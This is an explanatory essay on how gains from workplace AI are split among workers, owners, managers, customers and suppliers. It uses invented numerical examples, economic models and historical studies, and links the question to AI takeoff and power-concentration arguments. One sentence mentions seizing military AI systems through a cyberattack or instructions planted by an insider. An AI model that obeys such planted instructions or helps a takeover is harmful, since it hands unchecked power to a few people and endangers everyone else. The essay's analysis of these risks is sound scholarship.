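# Who gets the gains when AI makes work more productive, and what that says about an AI takeoff

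## What does it mean to capture a productivity gain, and what is a takeoff?

A productivity gain is more or better output from the same hours of work, or the same output from fewer hours. Employers have pursued such gains with machines for centuries, and now do so with artificial intelligence (AI) in office jobs such as programming and customer service. The extra value can go to workers as pay or free time, to owners as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the companies that sell the machines. Whoever receives it captures the gain. Economists, sociologists and historians have long studied what determines how the value is divided. The question also matters to people who study the long-run risks of AI, many of whom take seriously the possibility of a takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, mainly because AI does the research that improves AI. One worry is that if most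 of the gains already go to the people who run organisations, a takeoff will leave those people with most of the power as well.

### Ten people and eighty spare hours

Take an invented firm in which a team of ten processes insurance claims. Each person works 40 hours a week for $1,000. Together they handle 1,000 claims, and insurers pay the firm $15 for each. Of the $15,000 that comes in, $10,000 goes on wages and $3,000 on purchases such as software and postage, which leaves $2,000 for the owners. The firm then gives the team an AI tool, at first for next to nothing, and they finish their usual 1,000 claims in 20% less time: 320 hours instead of 400. Output per hour goes from 2.5 claims to 3.125, a rise of 25%. (The two percentages describe the same change, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.)

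The tool does not determine what happens to the 80 spare hours. The table shows six possible recipients of the gain, assuming that purchases grow in proportion to claims. Labour share here means wages as a share of the firm's revenue after purchases.

| Outcome | Hours | Claims | Revenue | Wages | Purchases | Left for owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 400 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | 83% |
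| Two jobs cut | 320 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | 67% |
| Four-day week, same weekly pay | 320 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | 83% |
| More output, same pay | 400 | 1,250 | $18,750 | $10,000 | $3,750 | $5,000 | 67% |
| More output, pay up 25% | 400 | 1,250 | $18,750 | $12,500 | $3,750 | $2,500 | 83% |
| More output, price cut to $12.60 | 400 | 1,250 | $15,750 | $10,000 | $3,750 | $2,000 | 83% |
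| More output, AI bill up $3,000 | 400 | 1,250 | $18,750 | $10,000 | $6,750 | $2,000 | 83% |

Cutting two jobs turns the whole $2,000 saving into profit. With the four-day week, workers get the saving as free time, and their hourly pay rises from $25 to $31.25. Keeping everyone at work for 40 hours is worth more, $3,000, because each of the 250 extra claims brings in $12 after purchases, but insurers must have 250 more claims to send.

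If pay then stays where it was, the owners take all $3,000. The programmer Steve Yegge, whom Willison (2026) quotes, pushes this case to its limit. He imagines one employee who is alone in using AI and does ten times the work in the same eight hours; the employer captures all of the value, and the employee goes home exhausted. A price cut hands the $3,000 to the insurers instead, who may or may not pass it on to their policyholders. And an AI supplier that knows what its tool is worth can raise its bill until the firm is back where it started, with a quarter more claims to process. (There is also an unofficial outcome. An employee who finishes early and tells nobody has captured a gain too, as an easier day.)

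CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free online economics textbook, defines labour productivity as total output divided by the number of workers. This measure leaves out any gain that people take as time off. By this measure, the four-day week produces no gain, since the firm still handles 100 claims per worker, while cutting two jobs raises the figure to 125.

### Keeping accounts of a gain

To capture a gain is to end up with part of it, whether as pay, profit, free time, easier work or lower prices. Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms*, worked out a way to measure this that starts from an accounting identity. Whatever a firm takes in, it pays out to somebody:

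pY = wL + rK + mM

Y is output and p its price; L is the number of employees and w their wage; K is capital and r the return on it; M is purchased materials and m their price. Comparing one period with the next and rearranging gives

ΔY/Y − s_L(ΔL/L) − s_K(ΔK/K) − s_M(ΔM/M) = s_L(Δw/w) + s_K(Δr/r) + s_M(Δm/m) − Δp/p

where Δ stands for the change and each s for the share of revenue that goes to employees, capital or suppliers. The left side is the gain: growth in output beyond what growth in inputs accounts for. The right side is the same amount as it reaches people, through better pay, better returns, better terms for suppliers and lower prices for customers. When the ten-person team goes to 1,250 claims, output rises 25% and so do purchases, which make up a fifth of revenue. The gain is therefore 25% − 5% = 20% of the original $15,000, which is the $3,000 in the table.

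The terms on the right can change in offsetting ways even when the left side is zero. Suppose the AI tool is useless, but the firm persuades the team that it could replace them and cuts their pay by 10%. Owners are $1,000 a week better off even though productivity hasn't risen. So a rise in profits after a firm adopts AI does not by itself show that owners captured a productivity gain from AI.

The equation also misses some losses. Its term for employees depends on the wage, so it leaves out people who lose their jobs. When the firm cuts two posts, the term is zero, because the eight who stay earn the same as before and the two who left are no longer counted. The equation doesn't measure effort either. If the team handles 1,250 claims by working through its breaks, the whole increase looks like a gain, even though part of it came from the ten employees' extra work. This is called work intensification,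 which means more effort, a faster pace, more tasks or a longer day without a matching rise in pay. The equation can miss changes in quality too. Lieberman and colleagues point out that when airlines pack more seats into a plane, measured output rises but passengers get a worse flight.

Research on the subject also often measures pass-through, the part of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. It can be calculated in two ways, and a figure means little unless the reader knows which was used. In the row where pay rises by 25%, workers get $2,500 of the $3,000 gain, so pass-through is 83%. Dividing the percentage rise in pay by the percentage rise in output per hour instead gives 25 over 25, or 100%.

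The labour share is the part of a firm's or country's income that goes to pay for work. A firm's labour share can stay steady even when workers capture none of a productivity gain. In the last column of the table, it falls to 67% when owners take the gain. It stays at 83% when workers take the gain, but also when customers or the AI supplier take it and workers get nothing.

### Surplus, outside options and bargaining power

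Only part of what a firm earns is available to divide. If the claims handlers could each earn $900 a week elsewhere, the firm has to pay at least about that much to keep them, and only the remaining $100 of each wage depends on this job. The outside option is what a worker or an employer would have if they parted. The surplus, which is the amount there is to divide, is the value an organisation creates beyond what its workers, lenders and suppliers could get elsewhere. CORE Econ calls one person's part of it economic rent, the difference between the benefit of a chosen action and that of the next-best alternative.

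CORE Econ's *Changing the rules* gives an example of an employer, Bunker, and a worker, either of whom could leave town. Leaving would give Bunker profits of 60 and the worker a quality of life of 50. Bunker offers the worker 51, just enough to stay, and keeps 169. When the worker's quality of life elsewhere rises to 80, Bunker has to offer 81 and keeps 139. The worker is 30 points better off but has won no more of the surplus, since in both cases staying gives the worker only one point more than leaving. The surplus has shrunk from 110 to 80 because leaving has become a better deal for the worker.

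Bargaining power is different from the outside option, though people often confuse the two in everyday talk. CORE Econ defines bargaining power as the extent of someone's advantage in securing a larger share of the rents. Stansbury and Summers (2020) define worker power as workers' ability to raise their pay above the level that would prevail without that power, and so to receive part of the rents of companies that face limited competition. By that definition, even a strong union may have little to win in an industry where competition has already passed the rents on to customers.

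Economists combine the two ideas in a formula, in which each side receives its outside option plus a fraction of the surplus. It is harder to say what sets the fraction. Lieberman and colleagues cite the management scholar Russell Coff, who argued that employees capture more when they can act together, when they hold key information, and when they are costly for the firm to replace, and that their share also depends on what they would lose by leaving. AI can change several of these at once, and in different directions for people on the same team. The tool that frees 80 hours also lets the firm handle the same number of claims with two fewer people, so most of the ten have a weaker case for a raise, while the one colleague who can reliably catch the tool's mistakes has a stronger one.

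### Owners, executives and middle managers

People who say that "management" gets the gains from AI may mean owners, executives or middle managers. Owners hold the firm's shares and receive what is left after it has paid everyone else. Executives run the firm for them and decide whether the 80 hours become a four-day week or two dismissals. They draw salaries, bonuses and often shares. Middle managers supervise teams and carry out such decisions, but they are employees on a wage. A team of eight may need less supervision than a team of ten, so dismissals that benefit owners can hurt middle managers.

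IESE, the business school where Garcia-Castro works, lists management as a claimant separate from shareholders, employees and government. Ordinary labour share statistics instead count an executive's salary as pay for work, just like a claims handler's. If the firm cut two jobs and gave the $2,000 to its chief executive as a bonus, wages would still total $10,000 and the labour share would stay at 83%. Executives can therefore gain while the labour share holds steady. Gains to owners can also lower the labour share even if managers get nothing.

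### How fast, and in how many hands

Definitions of takeoff measure different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two of the best known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time between AI that matches humans and AI that far exceeds them. That takes decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that is very fast, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double.

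As Sarma and colleagues point out, the two definitions diverge if AI improves quickly inside laboratories before companies put it to use. A takeoff by Bostrom's definition could then be over while the economy had hardly changed. A third definition, from Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is more closely tied to work. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the AI is good enough and that there is enough computing power to run the copies needed.

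All three definitions concern speed. A separate question, often called polarity, is how many people or organisations control the most capable AI at the end of a takeoff. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats the two as separate features of a takeoff in its textbook. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, though they admit that neither axis has a precise definition. In one scenario, progress stalls and small, cheap models spread widely. In another, a few American companies dominate, even though their AI still needs human oversight.

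Stories about AI often pair fast progress with a single winner, but the two don't always go together. In the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, the "hard takeoff" of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has both a sudden jump by one project and a single winner, while Christiano's slow takeoff has neither. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's entry has no sudden jump but still ends with one project far ahead. Faster progress may still concentrate power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that if the growth rate keeps rising, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. At the extreme, they write, one country, one company or even one person could hold almost all global power.

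Power here means more than wealth. A small group has concentrated power when it can decide important matters without needing others' consent or cooperation.

### From pay to power in four links

The argument that leads from the ten-person team to that outcome has four links.

1. The gains from AI now go mostly to the people in charge of organisations.
2. They go there for a reason that one can identify.
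3. That reason persists, or grows stronger, as AI improves.
4. A larger share of income brings power.

Any one of these claims can be false while the other three are true. The claim about who gains now is false if competition forces firms like the one in the example to cut their prices, so that customers get the $3,000. The claim about a reason is false if owners are ahead only because of timing, for example because the team's pay was fixed before the tool arrived and catches up at the next negotiation. Even a real reason may not last. If owners gain because theirs is the only firm with the tool, the advantage ends when rivals buy it too. If they gain because AI makes workers easier to replace, better AI might strengthen their bargaining position, or it might make the few people who can do what AI cannot scarce and expensive. And income may not bring power where governments tax it, or where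 it goes to millions of small shareholders who never act together.

If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a series of plausible steps can be much less likely than any one of them.

Some versions of the argument need fewer links. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from future automation rather than today's pay. It argues that as AI automates work, the labour share falls and economic power moves from labour to capital, which fewer people hold. Economic power then often turns into political power. This version doesn't depend on whether AI laboratories, chip makers or businesses that use AI gain the most, since the owners of capital hold all of them. A finding that managers gain little from AI in 2026 would not refute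 it, because it rests almost entirely on the last two links. Power could also become concentrated without any earlier change in income. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse list the takeover of AI systems that control a military, through a cyberattack or instructions planted by an insider.

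## What decides how a firm splits a gain, and how much do workers usually get?

Written out for the worker, the economists' formula for dividing the surplus is:

pay = outside option + share × (value per worker − outside option)

Value per worker is what the firm earns because this person works there, after it has paid its other costs. The share is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the worker's bargaining power. If a worker could get 60 elsewhere, has a value of 100 to the firm and has a share of 0.2, the surplus is 40. The worker gets a fifth of that, 8, on top of the 60, so pay is 68 and the firm keeps 32. If a new tool then raises the worker's value to 120, the surplus grows to 60, the worker's fifth grows to 12, and pay rises to 72. The worker gets 4 of the extra 20 and the firm gets 16.

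Now suppose the same tool lets less experienced people do the job. Other employers will pay less for this worker's experience, so the outside option falls to 50. Pay is then 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 64, which is less than before the tool arrived. The firm keeps 56, which is 24 more than at the start, although the tool added only 20.

Rearranging the formula makes it clear why the fall matters so much:

change in pay = share × change in value + (1 − share) × change in outside option

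A worker with a share of 0.2 gains 20 cents from each extra dollar of value and loses 80 cents for each dollar their outside option falls. If a tool adds 20 to the value of their work, a drop of 5 in their outside option cancels the raise. So for people with little bargaining power, AI's effect on demand for workers like them can easily matter more for pay than its effect on their own output.

The employer also has an outside option, which the simple formula sets at zero. If the AI could earn the firm 30 with nobody in the job, the surplus from keeping the worker would be 120 − 60 − 30 = 30, and pay would be 66. That is again below 68, even though the worker's prospects elsewhere haven't changed.

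None of this explains where the share comes from. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, derive a very similar pay rule from the cost of replacing people. In their model, a firm can hire newcomers at the market wage, but it has to recruit and train them, and each extra hire costs more the faster the firm grows. Its existing staff receive outside offers that it cannot match one by one, so it pays them more than the market wage to stop too many from leaving. Their pay is a weighted average of the market wage and what one more worker adds to revenue. The more a raise helps to keep people, the closer their pay is to what one more worker adds. If newcomers cost nothing to recruit and train, the premium disappears, and a firm that becomes more productive hires more people at the market wage until the last one brings in no more than that wage. A tool that gets new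 staff up to speed in weeks would push a firm in this direction.

### Paying for effort that the employer cannot see

Firms also pay above the outside option because they often cannot tell how carefully someone works, so they have to pay enough to make careful work worthwhile. This has little to do with negotiation. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models how AI changes this extra pay. The numbers below are invented but follow the model's rules.

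A worker can be careful or do the minimum. Careful work costs the worker 30 in effort and always produces output worth 100. Minimal work costs 10, and produces the same output 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. The firm sees only the output and cannot fine anyone, so its one instrument is a payment for good output. With a payment of 50, the careful worker ends up with 50 − 30 = 20, and the one who does the minimum ends up with 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20. Anything less than 50 and the minimum is the better choice. In general,

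payment = (cost of careful work − cost of minimal work) ÷ (1 − chance that minimal work succeeds)

If the worker's next-best alternative was worth 10, the firm is paying 10 more than it needs to keep them in the job. Economists call that extra an agency rent. The firm is left with a profit of 50.

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI reduces the effort of all work, but of minimal work most. A chatbot can draft a passable report in minutes, for example, but checking every figure in it still takes an afternoon. Suppose the effort of careful work falls from 30 to 28 and that of minimal work from 10 to 2. Minimal work is now more tempting, so the firm has to pay 26 ÷ 0.4 = 65 for careful work, which cuts its profit to 35. The firm earns more by accepting minimal work. A flat wage of 12 covers the worker's alternative and the remaining effort, output is good 60% of the time, and profit is 60 − 12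 = 48.

They call the first arrangement a good job and the second a bad one. The bad job is narrow and standardised, with low pay and little discretion. In the example, it leaves the worker 10 worse off and the firm 2 worse off. After subtracting the cost of effort, the bad job creates 58 in value, while the good job with AI would have created 72. The outcome depends heavily on what the worker could get elsewhere, as the table shows for the same invented firm. In the table, "Worker" means pay minus the cost of effort.

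| Worker's outside option | Before AI: worker | Before AI: firm | Job after AI | After AI: worker | After AI: firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50 | bad | 5 | 53 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | bad | 10 | 48 |
| 25 | 25 | 45 | good | 37 | 35 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | good | 40 | 32 |

Workers with poor alternatives lose the most. In the third row, the firm still wants careful work and has to pay more for it, so the worker gains at the firm's expense. In the last row, the worker's alternative is so good that the firm was never paying a rent, and the firm keeps the savings from the reduced effort.

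Fahn and colleagues argue that a firm may end up with AI even when it lowers profit, because the firm often can't choose whether its workers use it. As long as the pay scheme stays the same, any worker is better off using AI, and a chatbot is easy to use without the employer knowing. They cite a survey in which about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% of firms used personal AI tools for work. The firm can respond only by redesigning the job.

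Where a firm does control adoption, it will want the tool in the first row, and the worker there has good reason to resist. The firm cannot profitably compensate the worker, since it gains 3 and the worker loses 15. In Germany, works councils represent employees and have a legal say over some workplace technology, which can give workers who resist something like a veto. Resistance should be strongest in jobs where the rent is large and AI would end it.

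The damage can also spread from one firm to others. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, unemployed people take longer to find one, and every worker's outside option falls. That makes bad jobs attractive to more employers. In the version of the model that covers the whole labour market, total employment can also fall. Higher unemployment benefits counteract this by keeping workers' outside options from falling as far. More bargaining power for workers would also help, because firms would gain less from getting rid of rents.

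All of this assumes that AI lowers the cost of adequate work most. The evidence comes largely from studies in which AI helped weaker writers and customer-support agents more than strong ones. Those studies compare different people, which is not quite the same as comparing one person's careful and careless work. The worker's rent would also shrink under the reverse assumption. If AI cut the cost of careful work from 30 to 18 and that of minimal work only from 10 to 8, the firm in the second row would keep the good job but would need to pay just 28 for it. The worker would end up with 10 instead of 20, and profit would rise to 72. Fahn and colleagues offer predictions that could distinguish the two cases. If they are right, performance pay should fall for people who have few alternatives, even if their tasks look the same, and pay differences within a job should narrow.

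### A model in which workers gain

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, also start from hidden effort, but their conclusion is much better for workers. In their model, financial firms put investors' money into projects that either succeed or fail. Each project consists of many tasks, and the firm gives some to a machine and the rest to a worker, whom it pays only if the project succeeds.

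In another invented example, every 100 invested returns 150 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The machine's tasks add 45 percentage points to the chance of success. The worker's tasks add 40 if the worker makes an effort and nothing otherwise. Effort costs the worker 12, so the payment for success must be at least 30 for the extra 40% chance of receiving it to cover that cost. With a payment of 30, a worker who tries is paid 85% of the time and gets 25.5 on average, or 13.5 after the cost of effort. A worker who does nothing also gets 13.5 on average, because the machine alone succeeds 45% of the time.

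When the machine improves and adds 47 points instead of 45, the worker's 13.5 rises to 14.1 without any extra work. Colliard and Zhao call this the free-riding effect. The project is worth 3 more on average, of which the worker gets 0.6 and the investors 2.4. The financial firm gets none of it, because competition for investors' money forces it to pass on whatever it earns. The worker gets a fifth of the gain because the payment is a fifth of what success returns, and the share would be larger in jobs where it is harder to get workers to make an effort. Colliard and Zhao conclude that workers may capture a large part of what AI currently adds in finance. In their model, the gains can also go to fewer people. If AI gets better at tasks that only some firms have automated, investors move money to those firms, which need less labour but pay larger rents to the staff they have.

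The worker's rents last only as long as investors earn more by employing the worker. Suppose the machine could also do the worker's tasks, though badly, and would succeed 69% of the time on its own. Investors then get 103.5 without the worker and 104.4 with one. If the machine improves enough to succeed 72% of the time on its own, investors get 108 without the worker, so the firm drops the job. The worker loses the whole 14.1 at once, and investors gain 3.6.

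The two models differ in which part of the work AI makes easier. In Fahn and colleagues' model, AI makes the worker's own tasks easier, mostly when the work is only adequate, and adds nothing to the output of a careful worker. The firm would have to pay more for careful work without gaining more from it, so it stops paying for it. In the finance model, AI improves the tasks that the worker doesn't do, and the worker's effort is as hard as before. The firm still pays 30 for each success, but successes are more frequent and the project is more valuable. A claims handler who can approve an AI's draft decision without reading it is closer to the first case, and one who interviews claimants while the AI searches the files is closer to the second. In both models, the worker's rent grows as long as the firm insists on effort and disappears when it stops.

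Workers who understand this may try to influence how good the AI gets. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models an employee who can train an AI to imitate their way of working. In the model, training costs nothing and never makes the work worse, so training the AI as far as possible would produce the largest total gain. But the employee holds back in most cases, because training that mainly makes the job easier reduces the pay the employer needs to offer, and training that makes the AI good enough to work on its own can end the job. Employees who consider only the immediate convenience train the AI too much and then lose their jobs to it.

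Both the bad-job result and the finance result depend on effort being hidden, but AI can also reveal effort, for example by scoring every call a worker takes. In Fahn and colleagues' benchmark for this case, the firm pays for care directly. Pay equals the cost of effort plus the worker's outside option, which comes to 38 in the second row of the table. The job stays good and the firm keeps 62, but after the cost of effort the worker is left with 10, the same as the outside option. Colliard and Zhao cite a time-diary study by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that names such monitoring as part of the reason some workers put in longer hours without matching pay.

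### When rivals buy the same tool

In the bargaining example, a tool that raises output by 20% lifted value per worker from 100 to 120 because the firm still sold its output at the old price. If every rival buys the tool too, each firm can cut its price a little to win customers and still earn more than before, and the others have to follow. If competition is strong, the price falls until it is about a sixth lower. Value per worker is then back at 100, with 68 going to pay and 32 to the firm, as before the tool. Customers pay 100 for what used to cost 120, and workers gain only if they buy the product themselves.

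When a firm has few rivals, or customers who can't easily switch, its price stops falling earlier and more of the gain stays inside the firm. Fahn and colleagues expect early adopters of AI to earn extra profits from better quality. They expect those profits to fade as other firms copy the early adopters, while each firm still bears the cost of motivating its staff.

Employers also compete for workers, which can push pay up. If a tool makes every firm in an industry more productive and they all want to hire, everyone who can do the work has a better outside option. At a share of 0.2, a worker's pay rises 80 cents for each dollar that option improves. The estimates that follow compare firms that did well with similar firms that didn't, so they measure what workers get when their own employer pulls ahead. Workers could get very little of that gain and still benefit a good deal from progress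 that reaches all employers at once.

### What firms shared before AI

Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, reviewed studies that match workers' pay to their employers' accounts. When a firm's value added per worker was 10% higher, pay was 0.5% to 1.5% higher, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.15. At that rate, the worker paid 68 would get 0.7 to 2 of the extra 20 from the 20% rise in value, compared with 4 if the worker's share were 0.2.

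Correlations of this kind are hard to interpret because a firm's output per worker changes for many reasons, and some of them, such as a boom in the whole industry, raise pay everywhere. Kline and colleagues therefore used the US patent office's first response to an application, which can make one firm more profitable more or less by chance. They linked patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and their workers, and kept only firms applying for the first time, which were mostly small (the median had 17 employees). Within the same technical field and year, firms whose applications the office initially allowed had looked much like those it initially rejected, and had been on similar trends. Most patents are worth little, so the main comparison is among the fifth of applications that looked most valuable when filed. Among the other four-fifths, which served as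 a check, the office's decision made no detectable difference to profits or pay, as one would expect if the method works.

A valuable patent raised the surplus, which Kline and colleagues measure as profit plus wages, by about $12,400 per worker per year, and raised average pay by about $3,700. Workers thus received roughly 29 cents of each extra dollar. The elasticity was about 0.35, well above the range in the review by Card and colleagues. When Kline and colleagues ignored the patent decisions and related pay to surplus directly, they too got smaller figures, which suggests that the older method understates how much firms share.

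The average is 29 cents, but gains differ greatly between people in the same firm. The table shows how average yearly pay changed after a valuable patent.

| Group | Change in yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Already employed at the time of the application, and stayed | +$7,800 |
| New hires | none detectable |
| People who had left the firm | none detectable |
| Highest-paid quarter of the firm | +$8,100 |
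| Other three quarters | none detectable |
| Men | +$5,900 |
| Women | none detectable |
| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Everyone else | +$2,200 |

Workers who stayed at the firm got about 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker, or about 48 cents excluding anyone ever named as an inventor on a patent. Company officers, the senior managers whose pay US firms must list separately on their tax returns, gained enough to account for the whole rise in average pay. Kline and colleagues found no appreciable change in pay for workers below that level, though they can't rule out a small one. Owners also gained, with profits rising by about $9,100 per worker.

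Kline and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cost of replacing employees. They estimate that losing an additional experienced employee costs such a firm about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and that experienced employees receive about 73% of that cost as extra pay. Fewer people left after a valuable patent, especially in the better-paid half of the firm, which got the raises. This fits the idea that firms were paying to keep them.

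The estimate probably overstates the share workers would get from AI, for two reasons. A patent keeps rivals from copying the product, but most firms buy AI tools that their competitors can also buy, so they have less extra profit to share. A patent also leaves staff as hard to replace as before, and firms with valuable patents took on about 22% more people. An AI tool may make staff easier to replace, in which case the second term in the pay formula would lower their pay.

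Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) studied a similar question in *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, using Finnish records from 1988 to 2012. They compared men who worked at a firm when it applied for a patent with men who had never worked alongside an inventor, matching them on age group, education, type of job, firm size and intelligence scores from military service. After the application, inventors earned about 5% more than their counterparts, white-collar co-workers about 2% more and blue-collar co-workers 2.3% more. Entrepreneurs, meaning people who owned at least half of the company they worked in, earned almost 28% more.

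Aghion and colleagues then combined these percentages with each group's size and earlier pay to calculate its share of the total gain. Entrepreneurs received 44.6%, blue-collar workers 25.7%, white-collar workers 21.8% and inventors 7.9%. Blue-collar workers each got a small raise, but there were so many of them that together they received a quarter of the total. The total counts only earnings and leaves out profit that stayed in the company, so owners as a group may well have gained more. The estimated percentage raise for entrepreneurs is also the least certain. It halves to about 13%, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, when the analysis excludes firms whose number of employees was not recorded, many of which were small businesses run by their owners.

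In both the United States and Finland, the largest gains went to people near the top, but ordinary employees did better in Finland, and nobody has tested why. Kline and colleagues note that American firms of the kind they studied face few legal barriers to hiring and firing, which makes it cheaper to replace workers who got none of the gain.

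## Do employers choose technology to produce more or to control workers?

The bargaining formula calculates the split from how much a tool adds to the value of someone's work and how much it changes their outside option, and it takes both effects as given. But employers choose which tools to buy, and engineers choose which ones to build. Labour process theory, a tradition that goes back to Karl Marx, studies these choices. Its best-known claim is that employers often prefer a machine that makes them less dependent on the people who run it, even when a different machine would do the job about as well. If that is right, owners are well placed when a new technology arrives partly because their interests helped shape it.

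### Buying time and getting work

An employment contract fixes the hours and the pay, but it can't fix how much work gets done. Marx distinguished labour power, the capacity to work that an employer buys, from labour, the work the person then does. The theory is about how employers turn labour power into labour.

In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) introduce the theory to designers of workplace software and draw the working day as a line. Up to some point on the line, the worker is producing enough to cover the wage, and whatever they produce after that goes to the employer. In the invented claims firm, each handler processes 2.5 claims an hour, worth $12 each after purchases, or $30 an hour. That covers the $1,000 wage after 33 hours and 20 minutes, and the owners get $200 per handler from the rest of the week. With the AI tool, an hour brings in $37.50, so covering the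 wage takes only 26 hours and 40 minutes, and the owners get $500 if pay stays the same. Getting people to work faster without any tool would also shorten the time needed to cover the wage.

In the models of hidden effort, the firm solves this problem by paying workers enough to make careful work worthwhile. Labour process theorists focus more on another solution, reorganising the work so that less of it depends on the worker's decisions.

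The American writer Harry Braverman put this at the centre of the theory in 1974, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. *Real Subsumption and AI* (Mikamoto, 2026) explains that Braverman built on the ideas of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who wanted managers to collect the knowledge that skilled workers carried in their heads, do all the planning themselves and dictate every step. Taylor estimated that managers started with less than a tenth of that knowledge. Under his system, each worker got written instructions, prepared at least a day ahead, on what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, or of planning from doing.

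Dividing work up also makes it cheaper, and here the motives of control and productivity are hard to tell apart. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg 1988) cites an eighteenth-century account of button-making in Birmingham. A man stamped the metal buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child 1 or 2, and the man stamped at least twice as many buttons as he could have alone. The employer stopped paying a skilled man's wage for work a child could do, and output per penny of wages rose. An employer could want that saving without wanting power over workers.

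Taylor's method is only one way to get work out of people. Qin and Cheon summarise the types of control that Richard Edwards described in *Contested Terrain* (1979), all of which have to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. In a small firm the owner or a foreman does all this in person, often by bullying and favouritism. Technical control builds the direction into the equipment, as on an assembly line, or in a call centre where software puts through the next caller as soon as the last one hangs up. Large firms come to rely on bureaucratic control, in which supervisors apply written rules, job grades and promotion ladders, so that staff have a career to lose.

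Michael Burawoy asked why people often work hard when nobody is forcing them. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he described a machine shop where workers turned their piece rates into a game called "making out", in which they tried to beat the quota. Winning brought a bonus, recognition from workmates and some satisfaction in a dull job. But playing meant accepting the rules, so workers competed with the clock and each other and had less reason to argue with the owners about the quota itself.

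### The machine that recorded a machinist

The historian David Noble tried to show how the wish for control shaped one technology, machine tools, which are machines such as lathes that cut metal parts to shape. In American workshops of the 1940s, skilled machinists worked these tools with cranks and levers, so they decided how fast a job went. They often worked more slowly than they could, which was called pacing. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, lists their reasons, which included keeping some time for themselves, protecting a good piece rate from a cut, and making work last when layoffs threatened.

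Engineers found two ways to automate machine tools. General Electric (GE), Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The other method was numerical control, in which office staff turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description, then into a path for the cutting tool, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949. He passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a machine in 1952.

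Numerical control won out over record-playback partly for reasons that had nothing to do with workers. Noble acknowledges that the Air Force needed complicated parts that record-playback couldn't make, because the cutter had to move along four or five axes. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on the jigs and templates that guide a cutting tool. The government was also paying for it, with at least $62 million of military money between 1949 and 1959 by Noble's count. In 1955 the Air Force committed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory.

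For simpler parts, though, record-playback had several advantages. Like numerical control, it was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and a machinist could correct mistakes on the spot before production began. Small workshops could have used it without programmers or computers, but it never reached them. Giddings and Lewis, a major maker of numerical control systems, bought Gisholt and shelved Gisholt's version. GE's most popular control system kept the ability to record and play back, but mention of it soon disappeared from the manuals.

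When GE demonstrated record-playback to possible customers, one of them objected, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, while numerical control gave that to management, and asked why management shouldn't have it. Relations with the machinists were bad at the time. In 1946 they had led the biggest strike in GE's history, and the company's engineers began their automation project soon afterwards, in secret. But the project's first product was record-playback, so the engineers evidently hadn't set out with a clear plan to take programming away from the shop floor. The buyers were the ones unimpressed with record-playback. Much of this evidence is testimony that Noble collected about thirty years later, and the Air Force's money might have decided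 the outcome whatever managers preferred.

The buyers didn't get what they had hoped for either. Cutting tools wear down and metal castings vary, so operators had to keep stepping in to get usable parts. Many firms put unskilled people on the new machines, soon saw their mistake and upgraded the job. Some gave the work to their best machinists and paid them a premium, but kept the job's official grade low in case the skill ever became unnecessary. Operators also kept pacing their work by turning the speed dial down to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%, and others locked the dial, which stopped operators from making the adjustments needed for good parts.

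Later machines let operators edit programs on the shop floor. Noble compared two factories that used the same type of these machines, GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which were about the same size and made similar products. At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit, so a machine with a faulty program might stand idle all night. At Kongsberg the operators changed programs as they saw fit, and a programmer approved the corrected tape. Norway's metalworkers had a powerful union, which had hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center in 1971 to research the new systems. The factory also had a "data shop steward" who checked each new system for features that could measure individual workers.

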